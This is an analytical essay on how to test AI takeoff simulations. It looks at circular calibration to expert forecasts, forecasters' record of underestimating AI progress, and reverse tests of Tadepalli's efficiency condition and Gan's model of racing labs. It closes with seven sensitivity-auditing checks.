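A match with expert forecasts is evidence for a model if good models match more often than bad ones. Suppose a good model would land within two years of the experts' median date half the time, and a bad one a fifth of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is good by 2.5. But if the modeller keeps changing the inputs until the output is within two years of that median, good and bad models match equally often, so a match doesn't change the odds.

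The same problem arises when experts supply the inputs. An expert who already expects takeoff to last 26 years can work out that setting *b* to 1.2 makes the toy model produce that result, so running the model with that value only returns the expert's own forecast. Experts also read published models. If *AI 2027* led someone to expect AGI sooner, that person's forecast cannot confirm the model behind the scenario.

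Gan fitted the race model to a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure the AI Futures Project chose to illustrate a proposal for regulation. Gan then applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. Gan reports that if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The 53.6% depends on the original 75%, so a policymaker who quoted it as a finding about the accord would be relying on a number chosen to illustrate a different policy.

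Some of Gan's conclusions do not depend on the 75% figure. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because it leaves labs free to choose how much computing power they put into capability research. Other conclusions do depend on this judgement about risk, including which of two causes adds more to the risk from racing. If a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, competition for the commercial prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, and each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others accounts for the rest. If the chance is 25%, competition for the prize accounts for only 44%. (Both shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.)

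Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt also gave a figure of 75%, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. This agreement provides some support, but less than two independent measurements would. The AI Futures Project already draws on Greenblatt's estimates for other purposes, so the two figures may rest on much of the same reasoning.

### How good is the yardstick?

An independent comparison is still only as useful as the experts' forecasts, and AI researchers' survey answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Even for a single milestone, the framing of the question can shift the median by 10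 to 15 years. The answers also change over time, as the two medians had been 2060 and 2164 in a survey one year earlier.

A modeller whose simulation gave any date between 2047 and 2116 could therefore claim that AI researchers agree with it.

Forecasting tournaments produce better evidence, because the organisers can score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity and later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters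 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups' forecasts were too low on three tests of AI progress, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

More recent forecasts have had the same fault. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

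| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
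| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own predictions for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low.

These misses are weaker evidence than five independent errors would be. Several probably have the same cause, which is that AI progress sped up around 2024 and forecasters in early 2025 could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. And most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

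Experts have underestimated AI progress before, so if a simulation puts AGI earlier than they do, the disagreement is only weak evidence against the simulation. A simulation that matches their forecasts may share their error. Their record does not show how much to correct the forecasts, because a forecaster can badly underestimate AI's mathematics scores and still be right about how long takeoff will last.

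The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

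Reports of this result can easily mislead. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Combined with the 80% chance that it does, the date implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The question also asked panel members to predict what their colleagues would agree on rather than state their own beliefs. Critics found an error in how *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, had presented a similarly framed question, and the institute corrected it.

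### Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the risk that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this risk at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

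The panel members explained this fivefold difference by saying that rapid progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Modellers make faster takeoffs more dangerous in their simulations for the same reason. Agreement between the forecasts and such a simulation therefore shows that both groups accept the argument, but adds no evidence that the argument is right.

Future events will do little to show which forecasts were accurate. Progress up to 2030 cannot be both slow and rapid, so at least one of the two estimates will never be tested. If the world then reached 2100 without a catastrophe, that would barely distinguish a forecaster who had said 2% from one who had said 10%. The first had given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 90%, so the odds between them would shift by a factor of only 1.09. A catastrophe would shift the odds more, but too late to be useful.

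We also can't use accuracy on other questions to decide whose estimate to trust. In the institute's earlier tournament, the median expert gave a 3% risk of human extinction from AI, according to Longterm Wiki, and superforecasters gave much lower figures. But the two groups did about equally well on the questions that have resolved.

Predictions of smaller disasters are easier to check. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. A simulation that included events of this size would make predictions that people could test within a few years, whereas Gan's model includes only a single, final catastrophe.

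### Publishing the model's answer next to the modeller's

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, its forecasters published the simulation's results alongside their own adjusted views. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date was late 2030, but his personal median was mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly because the previous model had contained errors that were unknown at its release, so this one probably did too, and because the new model did not properly represent shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

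As with Halstead's open adjustment, readers can see that Lifland's own judgement made the date about a year and a half later. He also made a faster takeoff more likely, raising the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, so his adjustments did not all favour slower progress.

People can now score both the model's forecast and Lifland's later one. A single comparison is weak evidence, but a series of them would show whether his adjustments improve on the model. So far, developments in 2026 fit the model's earlier date better than his.

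Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was no more than five years away, but he suspected it was wrong and mostly adopted the model's forecast of a later date. His view therefore can't serve as a check on the model, and readers know this only because he described how he formed his view.

### Asking experts without the circle

Experts can help test a model if they forecast something that the model also predicts and that someone will soon measure. The modeller records their forecasts before running the simulation, then compares the forecasts and the simulation's results with the measurement.

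The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how this could work. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. A model with the recent doubling time of about four months would have predicted about 6.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed, and in October Todd considered a forecast of six hours by the end of the year on track. Checking the model's near-term predictions against METR's measurements tests it much better than checking whether its date for superintelligence matches the panel's.

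Scores on such questions can also help identify which experts to consult. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate panel members and examine their views on other topics. Their advantage may not carry over to questions about takeoff, but they are a better choice than experts selected for seniority.

If a model needs values that nobody has measured, the modeller can ask people who do not know what output their answers imply. An AI researcher asked for the returns to software research may know that progress accelerates when they exceed 1, and may pick a value to get a particular outcome. A safer approach is to ask one group how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed test score has fallen, and another how quickly research staff have grown. If their median answers are 0.9 and 0.8 a year, dividing the first by the second gives returns of about 1.1, a figure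 neither group chose. The modeller should commit in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is.

This prevents tuning, but the answers can still be wrong. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress would have skewed the forecast date just as much if she had not known how the estimate affected it.

AI systems could make this sort of elicitation cheap. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well they do on conditional ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many inputs to takeoff models are conditional in this way. An AI forecaster may also have read the published simulations, which would make it no more independent of them than a human expert who has read them.

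When a model and the experts disagree, the modeller can try to find out why before adjusting anything. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach to AI risk by bringing together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger to humanity over the next century. Surveys can also help identify the source of a disagreement statistically. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economic forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

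A modeller could do something similar by entering the experts' own numbers into the model. The panel's median date for AGI is about 18 years later than Lifland's adjusted forecast, although the two refer to different milestones. Suppose time horizons kept doubling every seven months from the panel's 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. AI would then complete tasks of one working year in mid-2032, and tasks of 125 working years in 2036. So the experts' slower short-term pace explains only part of the gap. They may also expect progress to slow down, as their median date for an eight-hour horizon is 2030, while their short-term pace would reach it in 2027. Or they may think that an AI able to finish year-long software projects would still be far from outperforming professionals in every other desk job. Researchers could ask them in a follow-up survey which explanation is right.

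## How can a reader check a published simulation step by step?

A reader with a calculator can find out how much of a published percentage depends on particular choices, without spending years scoring forecasts or needing an organisation to survey experts. Tadepalli's efficiency condition is a good place to start because it has only two inputs. It holds when *r*_E, the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, is above 1. It held in 56% of draws.

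### Reproducing the 56%

Tadepalli drew efficiency growth from a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.92 a year and a log standard deviation of 0.40. Staff growth was log-uniform between 0.64 and 1.15, with a median of 0.86. Four steps lead from these numbers to the published share:

1. The median ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and its natural logarithm is 0.067.
2. In logs, the range for staff growth is ln(1.15/0.64) = 0.586 wide. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, which gives 0.169.
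3. The two inputs are independent, so the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(0.40² + 0.169²) = 0.434.
4. The tipping point, *r*_E = 1, has a logarithm of 0. It therefore lies 0.067/0.434 = 0.155 standard deviations below the median, and a table of the normal distribution puts 56% of draws above it.

The same numbers give a 95% interval of 0.46 to 2.51, compared with the published 0.45 to 2.52. The difference comes from rounding and from treating the log ratio as exactly normal. So the 56% follows from the stated inputs. If the recomputed percentage had differed from it by several points, the reader would need to look for an error or an unstated input before going further.

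### Changing one choice

The reader then replaces one central value with another that a reasonable modeller could have chosen, keeping the spread at 0.434. The new share is the standard normal cumulative probability at ln(*r*_E)/0.434.

| Choice | Median *r*_E | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 1.07 | 56% |
| Primary estimate of efficiency growth (1.17) used alone | 1.36 | 76% |
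| Geometric average of the four efficiency estimates (0.71) | 0.83 | 33% |
| Returns estimated from computer chess | 0.83 | 33% |
| Computing power for experiments counted as research effort | 0.80 | 30% |

The primary estimate most closely matches what the model needs, but Tadepalli did not want to rely on it alone because it is based on limited data.

The geometric average is also easy to defend, since the model draws efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli chose not to pool the estimates in logs because the usual method gives more weight to estimates with narrow error margins, and one margin came from a different study. A plain geometric average with the published weights avoids that problem, although it gives the very low estimate of 0.09 more influence. The chess estimate is the weakest alternative in the table because chess programs are a poor stand-in for language models.

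Keeping the spread fixed is a simplification. Using the primary estimate's own error margin changes the 76% only slightly, to 74%, but using the chess estimate's much narrower margin lowers the 33% to 13%.

How the four studies are averaged also changes the main result. The published share of draws with an intelligence explosion is 49%. The capability condition holds in 85% of draws whichever average is used. If the efficiency condition holds in 76%, both conditions must hold in at least 61%, and if it holds in 33%, both can hold in at most 33%.

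The table therefore does not support the claim that the efficiency condition is more likely than not to be met. Tadepalli's more cautious conclusion, that an explosion is plausible but uncertain, holds under every change in the table. Efficiency also remains the tighter limit throughout, since even an efficiency ratio of 1.36 is well below the capability ratio of 3.45.

### The reverse test

The table listed alternatives and then showed their effect on the conclusion. A reader can also run a reverse test, which starts with the opposite conclusion. They search for defensible inputs that would produce it and report how far those inputs are from the published ones.

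In the 1990s Miller automated this kind of search with an algorithm designed to "break" a model's implications. When applied to World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the algorithm could uncover small changes with powerful effects. Tadepalli's formulas are simple enough to search by hand.

Reducing the weight on the primary estimate from 50% to 38%, and dividing the rest equally among the other three, would be enough to reverse the conclusion "more likely than not". No evidence shows that 50% is a better weight than 38%.

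The conclusion "plausible but uncertain" is harder to reverse. The efficiency condition would hold in fewer than 5% of draws only if median efficiency growth were below 0.42 a year, less than half the baseline. Only one of the four estimates, 0.09, is that low. The condition would hold in over 95% of draws only if staff growth were below 0.45 a year. The sector-wide rate of about 23% a year is well below that, and there is a reasonable case for using it, because the efficiency estimates also cover models from many developers. With that rate, both conditions would hold in almost every draw. The uncertainty in the conclusion therefore depends on counting staff only at the leading companies.

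The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is the most robust. Moving any one input to the end of its published range, with the others at their baselines, does not reverse the order. For example, setting the substitutability of research tasks to zero lowers the capability ratio to about 1.35, which is still above 1.07. The order reverses if the index for how quickly work becomes scarcer at longer task lengths also falls to the bottom of its range, which lowers the capability ratio to about 0.54.

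The 56% does not meet the standard that the economist Edward Leamer proposed for such cases. Under that standard, a conclusion is sturdy only if a range of assumptions wide enough to be credible produces a range of answers narrow enough to be useful.

A critic can misuse the reverse test, because moving every input to its most convenient extreme will reverse almost any conclusion. Before searching for a reversal, the critic should list the acceptable values for each input and their sources, and afterward report how many inputs had to change. A successful reversal shows only that the evidence in the model is not enough to choose between the two conclusions.

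### Seven checks in order

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, extended sensitivity analysis of policy models from the inputs to the whole process of making and using a model. They call this sensitivity auditing, and their seven rules include looking for unstated assumptions and checking whether modellers have understated the uncertainty to make a result look firm. A later version, in *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), also includes checking who might lose from a policy and whether the model leaves out their concerns.

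One of the 2012 examples is a Dutch public health institute's estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Auditors found 35 assumptions behind the figure. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the government had asked the institute to assume. The assumptions the auditors considered most problematic were hidden in numbers taken from other fields. Takeoff models have the same weakness when they take an input, such as how easily one research task can substitute for another, from studies of the whole economy.

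Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto for responsible modelling, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. When three of the group did this for forecasts of irrigated land, the estimates varied more than fivefold. The group also asked modellers to avoid needless complexity, match each model to its purpose, avoid false precision and admit what they do not know.

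For takeoff simulations, these practices and the tests from earlier sections can be combined into seven checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Run the code and reproduce the main result. The model fails if the code is missing or broken, or if the result differs by more than sampling error.
2. Find the origin of every input. "Assumed" is an acceptable answer. The model fails if an input that affects the conclusion has no stated origin.
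3. Separate targets from findings. The model fails if its maker presents a number as a discovery when it was a target of the calibration or follows from one by arithmetic.
4. Carry out the reverse test. A conclusion fails if a change no larger than the disagreement between published estimates reverses it.
5. Try a rival form, or at least remove one mechanism and recalibrate. A conclusion fails if it depends on equations that the evidence does not favour over the alternatives.
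6. Compare the model with data that its maker did not use to fit it. The model fails if there are no such data, or if it predicts them no better than a simple extrapolation does.
7. Look for dated predictions published in advance. The model fails if nothing that happens before the end of takeoff could count against it.

Doing the steps in this order saves work. Testing rival equations is of little use if the reader cannot reproduce the published result, and the reader cannot judge which changes are defensible without knowing where the inputs came from.

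### A different pattern in Gan's model

Gan's model of racing labs does well on some of these checks and badly on others, but not on the same ones as Tadepalli's.

| Check | Tadepalli | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduction | Efficiency share reproduced by hand; code available | Takeoff lengths reproduced by hand; model runs in a browser |
| 2. Origins | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Targets and findings | Passes | Passes in the table of inputs, less clear in the abstract |
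| 4. Reverse test | "More likely than not" fails; efficiency as the tighter limit does better | Ranking of causes fails; benefit of a common rule does better |
| 5. Rival form | No version with limited computing power for experiments | Some variants, but none in which labs react during the race |
| 6. Unused data | Fails | Fails |
| 7. Dated predictions | Fails | Fails, but comes close |

The lengths of Gan's takeoffs follow from one formula. If labs use *x* percent of their computing power for capability research, takeoff lasts

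12 × log₂(1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)) months.

At 50% this gives 18 months, and at the common rule's 0.06% it gives 69 months, both matching the published figures. The catastrophe probabilities need numerical integration, but readers can recalculate them on Gan's companion web page. The detailed records of where the parameters came from are available only on request.

The third check reveals more about this model. Gan labels the targets in the table of inputs but not in the abstract, which compares an 18-month race with a 69-month takeoff under a common rule. The 18 months is a target, while the 69 is a result. Gan also calculates that the commercial prize accounts for about 94% of the difference between what racing labs and a common rule require before accepting another month's delay. But Gan fitted the strength of the prize to make labs race at full speed, and the 94% mostly restates that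 assumption, as Gan acknowledges.

The ranking of causes fails the reverse test. The prize is the larger cause of the extra risk if the full-speed risk is 75% but not if it is 25%, and informed people's estimates of the full-speed risk differ by more than that. The benefit of a common rule holds up better. If safety research is a quarter less productive than the fitted value, the risk is 89% for racing labs and 7% for labs under the common rule. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all labs choose the same research share, so the two cases can't be compared.

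Gan changed the model's form in one respect. In the main version, the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, while in the alternative each new lab adds its own hazard. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five. In both versions, each lab chooses its research share once and never reacts to a rival's progress. People in the race experiment did react to their opponents' moves, so a version in which labs respond to each other would be a more important test.

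The common rule maximises the labs' own payoff and leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The 69-month takeoff is therefore the best common pace for the labs, but it may not be the best for the public.

Gan fitted nothing to measurements of real labs, so there are no data to hold back for the sixth check. The application to the White House accord comes close to passing the seventh. Gan's conclusion that the accord will not slow the race would be a testable prediction if it had a deadline and a measure, such as the share of computing power that the signatory AI companies use for capability research at the end of 2027. The test would require the companies to publish that share.

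### Would these demands stop useful work?

Exploratory modellers could reasonably object that new ideas rarely come with unused data and dated predictions. If every sketch had to pass all seven checks, people would publish fewer of them, and nobody could criticise the assumptions that went unpublished.

Opponents of a policy could also use the checks to delay it. Saltelli and colleagues recount that critics of a 2006 US government proposal on risk assessment saw it as an attempt to "bog the process down" in the name of transparency. Saltelli and colleagues also cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated scientific uncertainty to deny that smoking damages health. An AI company could similarly demand perfect evidence from any simulation that supports regulation.

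The best reply to the first objection is that the checks a model needs depend on what the modeller claims. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) says that not every rule of sensitivity auditing applies to every model, but that the rules are a sensible guide when an analysis is meant to inform policy. *Understanding the modelling process and model use* (Lo Piano, 2022) lists illustration, description, theoretical exposition, explanation and prediction as different reasons to model. A modeller who only wants to illustrate a mechanism can reasonably stop after the first three checks. One who claims to have found the main cause of something also needs the reverse test and a rival form, and one who offers a prediction needs all seven checks.

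The 2020 manifesto takes a similar position. Its signatories accept that thought experiments are useful but object to treating them as predictions, and they call for full disclosure, "not for an end to quantification". Small models are also the easiest to check. The audit of the efficiency condition took four lines of arithmetic. Andrea Saltelli complained in an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) that some models become so big and slow that nobody can study their properties.

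People often reuse numbers from a model labelled exploratory without repeating the label. Modellers can reduce this problem by stating the condition in the same sentence as the result: "If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, raising safety research to a quarter of computing power lowers it to about 54%."

Applying the same checks to every side helps counter deliberate delay. If someone rejects a simulation because it fails the sixth check, and then predicts a slow takeoff from intuition, their own forecast fails the first check. Governments may have to act before any model passes all seven checks, but they can still use the results of the reverse test, which show what they would have to believe for each policy to be a mistake.
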